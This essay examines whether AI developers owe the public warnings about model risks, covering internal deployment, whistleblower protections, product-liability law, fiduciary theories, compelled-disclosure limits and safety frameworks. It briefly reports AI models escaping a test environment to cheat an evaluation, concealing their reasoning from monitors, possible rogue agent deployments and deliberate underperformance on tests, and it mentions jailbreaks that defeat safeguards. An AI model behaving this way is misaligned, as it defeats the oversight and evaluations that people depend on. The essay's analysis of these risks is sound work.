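# Warning the public about AI risks: company duties, whistleblower protections and the limits of self-disclosure

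## What AI companies know that the public does not

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are known as frontier developers. Some laws define the category by the computing power used to train a model and by the company's revenue. Staff at these companies test a new model before anyone outside can use it, and often use it inside the company in the meantime. If the model is good at breaking into computers, or at misleading the people who check it, employees are usually the first to find out. They then have to decide whether to tell anyone outside, and how much.

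*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases in which companies had access to a model before the public did. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. For GPT-5, the documented period is only three weeks of testing by outside contractors, though OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Only a small set of cybersecurity partners got access after the announcement, and Anthropic did not plan a general commercial release. Most researchers could not test the model and depended on what Anthropic and its partners published.

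### What a developer holds

When a developer releases a model, it normally publishes a system card that describes the tests it ran, the dangers it found and the safeguards it added. The developer has much more information than the card contains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the records that an outside auditor might ask for, including the test questions, the scoring rules and the logs of the model's answers. Without these, a reader of the card often cannot tell under what conditions a test ran, or whether the company softened or left out a bad result.

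The company also knows how it uses its own models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how employees often work with a "helpful-only" version, built to comply with any request. Such a system may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Outsiders have no independent way to learn how many people can use it or how closely anyone monitors what it does.

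AI companies also have records of things going wrong. A developer can look across its customers' accounts and notice that someone is seeking help with a cyberattack, while each customer sees only their own conversations. It can also log misbehaviour by models it uses internally. Some of these incidents become public. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. An attack like that can leave traces on the victim's machines, but if a model deceives its testers and does nothing further, the only traces are on the developer's machines.

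Staff may also know which phrasings still get past a model's refusals and which attacks the monitoring misses. Companies have a decent reason not to publish these details, since true information can help an attacker (this is called an information hazard). Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how someone might use their systems towards chemical or biological weapons. Secrecy is perhaps harder to defend for records of the company's own deliberations, such as board minutes, approval emails, and the thread in which a tester objected and a manager replied. Anyone who wants to establish whether the company acted on what it knew will need those records.

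### Why the released product does not reveal it

Anyone can buy access to a model and test it, and outside testers do find real faults this way. But the product on sale differs from the system in the laboratory because it has refusal training, content filters and limits on use. If it declines to help with a dangerous experiment, the tester learns that a safeguard held on that occasion, but not what the model could do for an attacker who got round the safeguards.

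People who see only a model's answer also learn little about how the model reached it. Developers can read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but outsiders often cannot. Brundage and colleagues expect final answers to become less informative as systems combine several interacting models. They also worry about models that deceive on purpose, or that do badly on a test to look harmless.

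When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders have no product to examine. A model on the market attracts user complaints, research papers, press coverage and scrutiny by rivals, whether or not its maker wants them. Internal use generates none of these, as Kwon and Casper point out, and this creates a circular problem for governments. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let regulators demand code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would already have to know which company to investigate.

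Professional evaluators can learn somewhat more about a model than customers can, but they often have only "black-box" access, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). This means they can question the model and read its answers, but cannot look at its internal workings.

In a pilot that covered February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on this information, which customers could not have got from a chatbot, and concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human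 knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust against security and monitoring.

Even so, the public got a filtered account. The companies could redact non-public information about themselves or leave the pilot silently. METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

### How large the gap is

This gap in knowledge may matter less than it seems. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck guessed that an employee's access to private information would be worth as much to him as being able to see 2.5 months into the future. His estimate was close to the median among the company staff he had asked. He argues that competition pushes developers to release models soon after finishing them, and that an employee learns only some of one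 company's secrets. There have been exceptions, such as o1, an early model trained to reason at length, which by his account OpenAI kept secret for ten months.

Buck presents the number as a guess. It also applies to an unusually well-connected researcher, who talks to people at these companies all the time. A legislator or an ordinary citizen knows much less. Buck thinks insiders have the greatest advantage in knowing how companies train current models to behave, what tends to go wrong, and how they prevent misuse. A warning would draw on this knowledge, so even if the average gap is modest, outsiders could be far behind on the particular fact a warning depends on. Buck expects the gap could become much larger if one company pulled ahead and kept its best models for its own research.

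Developers may not know the risks of their own systems either. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) found it unclear whether companies assess internal systems the way they assess released ones. If they do not, they will tend to discover faults only after something has failed. A company that has issued no warning may therefore be hiding a danger or may not have checked for one.

### Two kinds of warning

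Anthropic was warning about its own technology when it announced Mythos Preview and explained why it would not release the model generally. It chose the date, the wording and the evidence.

An employee's warning is about the company, for example that managers are ignoring a test result or have misled the public about a risk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November 2026 and based on more than two dozen sources, described alarm among staff at both companies. According to IBTimes UK's account of the article, the sources described internal models that concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees feared that leaders would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements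 that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Readers have no test logs to check what either the staff or the spokespeople said.

These employees were also talking about the technology, but their warning was of a different sort because the company did not control what they said, and they spoke partly because they doubted what it would do.

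A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Retaliation is punishment for the report. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists termination, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments as examples. For employees who hold shares in the company, losing them can be a greater threat than losing the job.

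Two kinds of contract can keep an AI company's employees quiet. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal non-public information, such as an unpublished test result. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, for example by calling its published safeguards careless, even if everything they say is true and already public. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies objected to such restrictions in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

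Many AI developers publish a safety framework that states which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. These written commitments help whistleblowers, because an employee who can show that the company broke its own framework has a much more definite complaint than one who thinks the model is too risky. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its framework can face a fine.

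### Who can act on the news

The same finding is worth different things to different recipients.

| Who hears of it | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and the board | Repeat the test, add safeguards, restrict internal use, delay or cancel a release | They also answer for deadlines and revenue |
| A regulator | Ask questions, compare the company's conduct with the law and its own framework, seek penalties | It depends heavily on what the company or an employee supplies |
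| Police or a likely victim | Investigate a suspect, protect a person in danger | They need a particular person or threat; they can do little about a model in general |
| Other companies | Look for the same flaw in their own models, repair software that the model can attack | They are often rivals of the company with the bad news |
| The public | Press legislators, investigate, stop buying, refuse to work for the company | People outside cannot easily check the claim, and attackers read the news too |

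The right regulator to contact depends on the place and on who is reporting. Kodama and Chen direct staff to California's Attorney General, federal authorities or the European AI Office, while in California developers send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The table also includes other companies because models share weaknesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) written for one language model also worked on many others. A developer that repairs its own model and tells nobody may leave other companies' models with the same weakness.

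Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often put public disclosure first, because citizens, journalists and academics often identify technological harms. The public cannot fix a model or fine anyone itself, but news coverage prompts people in power to respond. After the Axios article, Representative Greg Casar wrote that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year.

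In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that publicity also works for a commercial reason, because companies fear that their staff will conclude they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He advocates such pressure, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry that competes hard for a few researchers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes voluntary commitments and recent legislation as moving towards confidential disclosure. A government may therefore know of a danger that has not been disclosed to its citizens.

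### An invented case

Suppose a tester at an AI developer is testing a model three weeks before its release. She gives the helpful-only version, which never refuses requests, a laboratory procedure for producing a dangerous pathogen, containing a deliberate mistake. The model spots the mistake and explains how to correct it. The version meant for customers refuses, but she gets around the refusal in two attempts out of forty. The head of product thinks two in forty is tolerable and expects a new filter to catch the attempts that get through. The head of safety answers that the company's framework requires stronger safeguards at this level of capability, and that three hundred employees can already use the helpful-only version.

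The managers and the board can do the most, and can act soonest. They can repeat the test, cut internal access that afternoon and hold the release. They can also warn the public about the company's own technology by describing the finding in the system card. If they side with the head of product and publish nothing, the tester's complaint is then about the company's conduct.

She could take it to a regulator, who could ask for the test logs and compare the release plan with the framework. It is harder to judge whether two failures in forty is an acceptable rate, and the regulator might need outside experts for that. The police have nothing to investigate, because nobody has misused the model. That would change if, after release, a customer's account showed the same questions alongside a plan to hurt someone.

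Other developers could run the flawed procedure on their own models. Her employer could send them the test without the model's answers, but if she sends it herself, she may well breach her confidentiality agreement.

If a whistleblower warns the public that a model's safeguards are weak, an account detailed enough to convince a sceptic might also reveal to an attacker which model to try and how. If she keeps it vague, the company can reply that its safeguards work, and nobody outside the company could show who is right.

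## Whether AI developers owe the public a warning

Suppose the tester's employer releases the model and publishes nothing about the two failures in forty. The company has wronged people outside it only if it had a duty to warn, meaning a moral or legal obligation to tell people about a danger it knows of and they don't. Several arguments support such a duty, but they differ in how much the duty would require.

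### The developer knows and others do not

The simplest argument starts from what the company knows.

1. Someone who knows of a serious danger to other people, and can tell them at little cost, ought to tell them.
2. AI developers know of serious dangers that other people do not know about.
3. They can tell people at little cost.
4. So they ought to tell people.

Almost everyone would accept the first premise for a person who sees that a bridge is down and can warn drivers. But in most US states, a stranger who silently watches someone walk towards a cliff edge is not legally liable. Courts make exceptions for some relationships, such as that between a therapist and a dangerous patient in California's *Tarasoff* case.

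The second premise is more problematic. A company that never tests for a danger doesn't know about it, so on this argument it owes nobody a warning. A careful company would therefore have heavier duties than a careless one. We could add a duty to look for dangers, but a company's knowledge of a danger cannot explain why it had to look for it.

The third premise fails in some cases, since publishing the phrasing that defeats a safeguard helps attackers. A warning is also worth giving only to people who can act on it. A driver can brake and a software maintainer can repair a flaw, but most people who read that a model can correct a pathogen procedure can do little except press politicians to act. The argument applies equally to an outside researcher who finds the same flaw, so it does not explain why developers in particular owe the public a warning.

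### The developer made the danger

A stronger argument relies on the company's part in creating the risk.

1. Whoever creates a danger to others must take reasonable steps to prevent it from harming them.
2. A developer creates a danger when it trains a model with dangerous abilities and puts it to use.
3. If some of the danger remains after the developer has added safeguards, telling the people exposed to it is one of those reasonable steps.
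4. So the developer must tell them.

Something close to the first premise is already law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, requires everyone to take reasonable care to avoid injuring others. A company owes this care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, customer or not. The duty also covers a company that never looked for risks, because a reasonable maker of dangerous things would test them.

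A developer might dispute the second premise by arguing that the criminal who misuses a model creates the danger. Lawyers call this defence *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow it only for sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them. Getting past a safeguard that fails in two out of forty attempts would probably not count as sophisticated. The developer might also reply that a rival would soon have built the same thing. That may be true, but the developer still chose to build this model and is the one with its test logs.

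Under this argument, the developer's main duty is to make the model safe. The duty to warn covers the danger that remains, so a company that repairs a fault before anyone is exposed to it may owe the public no warning about that fault.

### Others bear the risk without having agreed to it

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and asks the family in the back seat whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström, a mathematician, compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5. In Altman's case, nobody has a reliable figure for the risk, and the possible benefits and harms are both far greater. The driver, unlike Altman, also asks the people he would endanger.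 Häggström thinks all three differences oblige Altman to be more careful than the driver.

An argument for disclosure along these lines would go as follows.

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk for one's own gain unless they have agreed to it.
2. AI developers expose the public to a serious risk, and profit from doing so.
3. People cannot agree to a risk that they do not know about.
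4. So developers must at least tell the public about the risk.

The first premise is too strong as it stands, because if every affected person had a veto, nobody could build a dam or an airport. Häggström takes this point from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who also thinks that anything short of a veto should not be called "informed consent". For large engineering projects, Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent from the population as a whole instead of individual consent. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters who were well informed about it, and he thinks we have neither.

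The case for disclosure is better on this collective version, because voters cannot be well informed about test results that only a company has seen. One objection to this version is that societies almost never vote on a technology in advance. There was no vote on the car, for example, and governments wrote most of the rules after people had been hurt. That approach is tolerable when a society can recover from its mistakes, but Häggström is writing about the possible extinction of humanity.

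The size of the risk matters a great deal, since Häggström would not object to a one-in-10<sup>30</sup> chance of disaster. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people would kill 8,000 on average. He takes this figure seriously but does not rest his case on it, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops below one half at the 35th release.

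Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, an estimate many people would dispute. He also argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. That argument matters more for disclosure than his estimate does, because even someone who finds him far too pessimistic would need the companies' evidence to prove him wrong.

The second premise also leaves out that customers benefit from AI, and that everyone might if it speeds up medical research. But people who never use a chatbot also bear the risk, and nobody has asked for their consent. Warning them would not be enough to get it, just as a driver who announces that he is going to jump the bridge and then accelerates does not have his passengers' consent. Häggström concludes that it is wrong for the companies to keep building ever more powerful systems without meaningful guarantees of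 safety, and a warning would not make it acceptable.

### Engineers' codes

Another argument appeals to rules that engineers have already accepted.

1. Professionals should follow their profession's code of ethics.
2. The main engineering and computing codes put public safety first and tell members to report dangers.
3. The people who build frontier models are engineers or computing professionals.
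4. So they should see to it that the public hears about serious dangers.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) tells engineers to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. When overruling an engineer's judgment endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), in its code, asks members to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) asks computing professionals to report signs of risk in a system, and accepts that they may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. It adds that careless or misguided reports can also do harm.

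The codes therefore support telling someone who can act, but not necessarily the public. The NSPE code generally requires confidentiality, except where the law or the code itself requires disclosure.

A bigger weakness is that these codes apply to individuals, such as ACM members, and not to companies. They may give the tester a duty to speak up, but they do not directly give her employer one. Nobody needs a licence to train a neural network, and a professional society cannot expel a researcher who never joined. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted the industry to adopt codes of conduct and impact statements, alongside protection for whistleblowers, because legislators at the time were reluctant to act. Her subject was discrimination by algorithms, but the proposal would apply here too. However, a company can rewrite its own code when it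 becomes inconvenient.

Voluntary standards can gain legal force. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI companies, which have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and committed to safety standards. A plaintiff could cite those commitments to show what reasonable care requires.

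### What the law requires of a manufacturer

The nearest thing to an existing legal duty is a manufacturer's duty to warn about its products. In California, a judge can give jurors a standard instruction on it, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025). The plaintiff has to prove all of the following:

1. The defendant made, distributed or sold the product.
2. It knew, or reasonably should have known, that the product was likely to be dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.
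3. It knew, or should have known, that users would not realise this.
4. It did not give an adequate warning.
5. A reasonable company in its position would have given one.
6. The plaintiff suffered harm.
7. The lack of a warning was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

California also has a strict version of the claim, under which a company can be liable however careful it was. In a negligence case, a company can win by showing that a prudent seller might reasonably have said nothing. Under strict liability that is no defence if a warning was feasible and the lack of one caused the injury. Canada has only the negligence version, according to the law firm Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*

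A manufacturer must consider the buyer and anyone else whom the product's "probable use" might endanger. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2017) cites a definition of products liability that includes bystanders.

The duty can also arise after the sale, which matters for AI because users keep finding new abilities in models already on the market. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* describes a case in which a manufacturer learned of dangers only once its product was in use, and the court held that a jury could still find a duty to warn. A federal court in New Hampshire considered the same issue after Roderick Jenks fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack in 2006 and was seriously injured. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of another person who had died in such a fall had written to the manufacturer, Textron,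 and asked it to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the letter on within the company. Textron began adding the warning in 2008.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the judge allowed a claim based on a continuing duty to warn. He relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow. It sets four conditions for a duty to warn after a sale:

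- The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and can assume they are unaware of the risk.
- The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead, but a letter that got no further than one lawyer illustrates how a company can know about a danger and do nothing.

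Whether any of this applies to chatbots depends partly on whether they are products. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that software seemed usually not to count as a product unless it was part of a physical object. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let failure-to-warn claims against the chatbot company proceed. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) takes the ruling to mean that a chatbot may count as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. The two readings are probably close, because at that stage the judge was deciding only whether the claims could continue.

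A jury will sometimes hold a company liable for failing to warn about software. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury considered whether Meta and YouTube had failed to warn a young woman about the dangers of their platforms. It found against the companies on every question about negligence and failure to warn, by ten votes to two (Good Morning America, 2026). It awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026).

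Plaintiffs are now making similar claims about AI. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over the death of Alice Carrier, brings failure-to-warn claims against OpenAI under both strict liability and negligence. The plaintiff still has to prove these allegations.

### Where failure to warn fits AI badly

In these cases the injured person used the product, and a warning might have changed what they did with it. Many of the dangers that worry AI developers' own staff are different. If someone uses a model to plan an attack, the victims may never have used it themselves. An on-screen warning would reach only the attacker, who already knows what the model can do and wants it for that reason.

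The lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University show how difficult it can be to prove that a developer owed a warning. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has replied that it had no means of knowing his plans and owed nobody a warning that would have stopped the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also denies that ChatGPT is a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Bystanders have legal protection in principle, but they would have to show whom OpenAI should have warned and what that person could have done to stop the attack.

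Some harms have no obvious plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of election interference, which may damage a whole society without injuring any one person or their property. In other cases the victim may never find out that AI was involved, such as when a criminal uses it to steal her bank login.

Companies may argue that they could not have foreseen a harm that has never happened before. In a case about prescription drugs, the California Supreme Court held that manufacturers need not warn of risks that are "merely speculative or conjectural". An AI developer might make the same argument about the first engineered pandemic, but would struggle to do so if it had spent years telling the public that one could happen. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company's own warnings help to show that it foresaw the harm.

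This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise silence. *Catastrophic Liability* argues instead that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. Both could be true, depending on the statement. Vague talk of catastrophe shows that a company foresaw the danger, while a specific warning that tells people how to protect themselves is evidence that it took care. But a company that expects to lose money either way may still prefer to say little.

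The plaintiff must also prove that a warning would have helped. Some states make this easier with a "heeding presumption", explained in ALFA International's *What is the “Heeding Presumption” in Products Liability Warnings Cases?* Once the plaintiff offers evidence that a warning was inadequate, the court presumes she would have followed an adequate one unless the defendant offers evidence that she would not have. It is much harder to presume that a warning would have led a legislature to pass a law or a hospital to buy different supplies. Even when the plaintiff is a user, as in the social media trial, it is difficult to say how much of a young person's distress comes from the platforms, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) noted.

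The First Amendment may also be an obstacle. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that its protection of free speech covers what chatbots write. If courts agree, most injury claims over a chatbot's answers would probably fail. A suit over the company's own failure to warn might survive, though the two kinds of claim are hard to separate when the danger lies in the answers.

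A model that a company uses only internally has no outside users to warn. If it escaped and damaged other people's computers, its developer might be liable for ordinary negligence, but only after the damage. Litigation also often takes years or even decades, and no court can collect more than a company owns. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that if they had to choose between lawsuits and regulation to govern frontier AI, they would probably choose regulation.

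### Companies as fiduciaries

Some legal scholars would prefer to base a duty to warn on a relationship of trust. A fiduciary must put another person's interests ahead of their own, as a lawyer must for a client. Fiduciaries usually have to disclose anything that seriously affects that person's interests, so if AI companies were fiduciaries of the public, a duty to warn would follow almost directly.

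Jack Balkin, a professor at Yale Law School, proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that the law treat some online companies as fiduciaries. People give these companies sensitive information, depend on their services and cannot check how they operate, much as patients depend on doctors. Balkin concludes that the companies owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. A chatbot that people tell about their illnesses and marriages fits this description at least as well as a search engine does.

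Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe duties to their shareholders. A company that earns money by holding its users' attention cannot easily be loyal to both users and shareholders.

A more basic problem for public warnings is that Balkin's duties are owed to users. A lawyer's loyalty to a client often means taking the client's side against everyone else. If a customer asks a model for help with something that endangers the neighbours, the duties of loyalty and confidentiality both favour the customer, because the neighbours are not clients.

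Balkin argued in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017) that companies also have duties to people who are not their customers. He compared the harm their algorithms cause to pollution, which a factory must not push onto its neighbourhood. This seems a better basis for a public warning, but it has little to do with loyalty and rests instead on the principle that whoever creates a danger is responsible for it.

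One could instead make the company a trustee for humanity. OpenAI's 2018 charter already states that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Beneficiaries can normally sue a trustee, but an ordinary person would struggle to enforce OpenAI's charter. The eight billion beneficiaries also want different things, so a trustee who had to serve them all would have wide freedom to decide what was good for them.

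### Protecting the public and informing it

In the guardian role, a company tries to protect people by its own decision, for example by holding a model back. A duty to inform leaves the decision to others. Anthropic did some of both with Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general sale while publishing its reasons. A company could also do only one, by canceling a model and never mentioning it or by releasing a model together with every alarming test result.

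The usual objection to relying on private companies to protect the public is that nobody elected them. A company that judges a model too dangerous for the public but suitable for a few partners is choosing who gets to defend themselves first. Citizens cannot vote the company out, and they cannot challenge its reasons if it keeps them private.

Defenders of the guardian role reply that a developer with a dangerous model on its servers can't avoid making a choice. Releasing the model also makes a decision for everyone, and probably one that is harder to undo than withholding it. Waiting for a mandate from voters is in practice a decision to hold the model back.

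The reply is right that the company cannot avoid choosing, but that does not entitle it to choose in secret or settle the matter for good. It could hold the model back for now, explain why, and let a government or the public take over the decision. The company's lack of a mandate is therefore a reason to inform people, even if it was right to withhold the model. The company will still act as a guardian to some extent, because someone there has to judge which details would help an attacker.

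### Warning while continuing to build

In May 2023 more than 350 people who work on AI, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amnesty International, in *Global* (2023), saw a "brutal double irony" in this, saying that the people giving the warning were building the technology and already had the power to make sure it did no harm.

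Häggström rejects the idea that these leaders are unaware of the risk. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Critics who call the leaders' position incoherent argue that people who believed this would stop developing AI, so the leaders either do not believe it or are knowingly doing something terrible.

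A developer can warn the public about AI systems and still build them without contradicting itself if it believes that someone will build them whatever it does, that it will build them more safely than its rivals, and that its joining the race does not speed it up enough to cancel the benefit.

These beliefs may not be true, and the history of the industry counts against the last one. According to Häggström, OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. Each group thought it would develop AI more safely, and now four companies are competing. He adds that explaining the companies' behaviour does not excuse it, and compares them to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

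Hypocrisy may be a fair charge against a company that builds AI it calls dangerous, but it doesn't make the warning wrong, just as a doctor who smokes is still right about cigarettes. Some critics suspect that the companies' warnings double as advertising, which is a reason to ask for evidence. A company still has a duty to warn the public honestly, and it has even more reason to do so if it keeps exposing people to the danger.

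### What US law can make a company say

If companies will not warn the public voluntarily, a legislature might require them to. In the United States, the First Amendment limits such requirements because it restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them.

The most permissive rule comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to mention those costs. It could compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of his services if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Federal appeals courts have since upheld some disclosure requirements with other purposes, such as protecting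 health.

The Supreme Court showed the limits of this rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court found that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice was not about the clinics' own services and abortion is a controversial subject. It also rejected a notice for unlicensed clinics as too burdensome, partly because some would have had to print it in as many as thirteen languages. The Court said it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", but warnings about AI have no such history.

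*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case closer to the technology industry, concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. In the court's view, the state was forcing companies to give opinions on contested political subjects, so the requirement had to meet strict scrutiny, the hardest test in constitutional law. Weeks earlier, the same court had ruled against another California law, which required online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content.

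Courts may also reject a mandatory warning when scientists disagree about the risk. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. One international agency had classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but US regulators and others disagreed, and the court concluded that the state could not make sellers take one side.

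These cases suggest that a disclosure law is safest when it requires only facts about the company's own product. A legislature could require a developer to publish which tests it ran and the results, or whether it followed its own safety framework. It is harder to predict how courts would treat a law that required a company to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, since such estimates are partly opinion and experts disagree widely. A confidential report to a regulator would probably meet less resistance than a public statement, but it would not warn the public.

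A law could probably require the tester's employer to publish that its safeguard failed in two of forty attempts. If the law also made the company declare the model too dangerous to sell, the company would have a good chance of getting that requirement struck down.

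## How a company warns about a dangerous capability

Suppose the tester's employer decides to warn people about its model, either because a law requires it or because its managers accept a duty to. The managers have to judge whether the result is serious enough to announce, whom to tell before the public, how much detail to give, and whether to hold the model back in the meantime. These choices involve tradeoffs, since an early warning has little evidence behind it and a detailed one may help attackers.

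### Which results set off a warning

Most developers try to settle this in advance in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level for hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
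- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

It is hard to tell from a test whether a model has reached this level. A model that fails today may succeed next month with better tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not prove that it has. The company therefore also relies on experts who attack the model by hand, and on outside evaluators.

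When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the capability threshold because it could not rule that out. This approach leads to earlier warnings but more false alarms, and people may stop listening to a company that raises too many. But a company that waits for proof may go on using the model internally for weeks while nobody outside knows. Erring toward early warnings is probably better, provided that the company later reports whether they were right.

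A company can also warn people before it has a particular model to worry about. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* in December that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. The following February, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A forecast like this gives attackers almost no useful information, but it also gives software makers little to act on.

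Capability thresholds don't fully cover the invented tester's finding. Her model's knowledge of pathogens is a capability, but the argument at her company was about a safeguard that failed in two out of forty attempts. OpenAI's rule for such cases is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk, and OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient.

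### Who hears first

Announcing a danger to everyone at once can make it worse, because attackers read the announcement too. Security researchers deal with this information hazard by telling a program's maker about a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days.

In 2024 a group of policy researchers proposed a similar system for dual-use capabilities, abilities that can serve both attack and defence. A finder, such as the developer's test team or an outside academic, would report the ability to a coordinator, ideally an office of the US government. The coordinator would judge how urgent the report was and pass it to defenders who could act on it, such as government agencies, other AI companies or, for a biological danger, the firms that make DNA to order.

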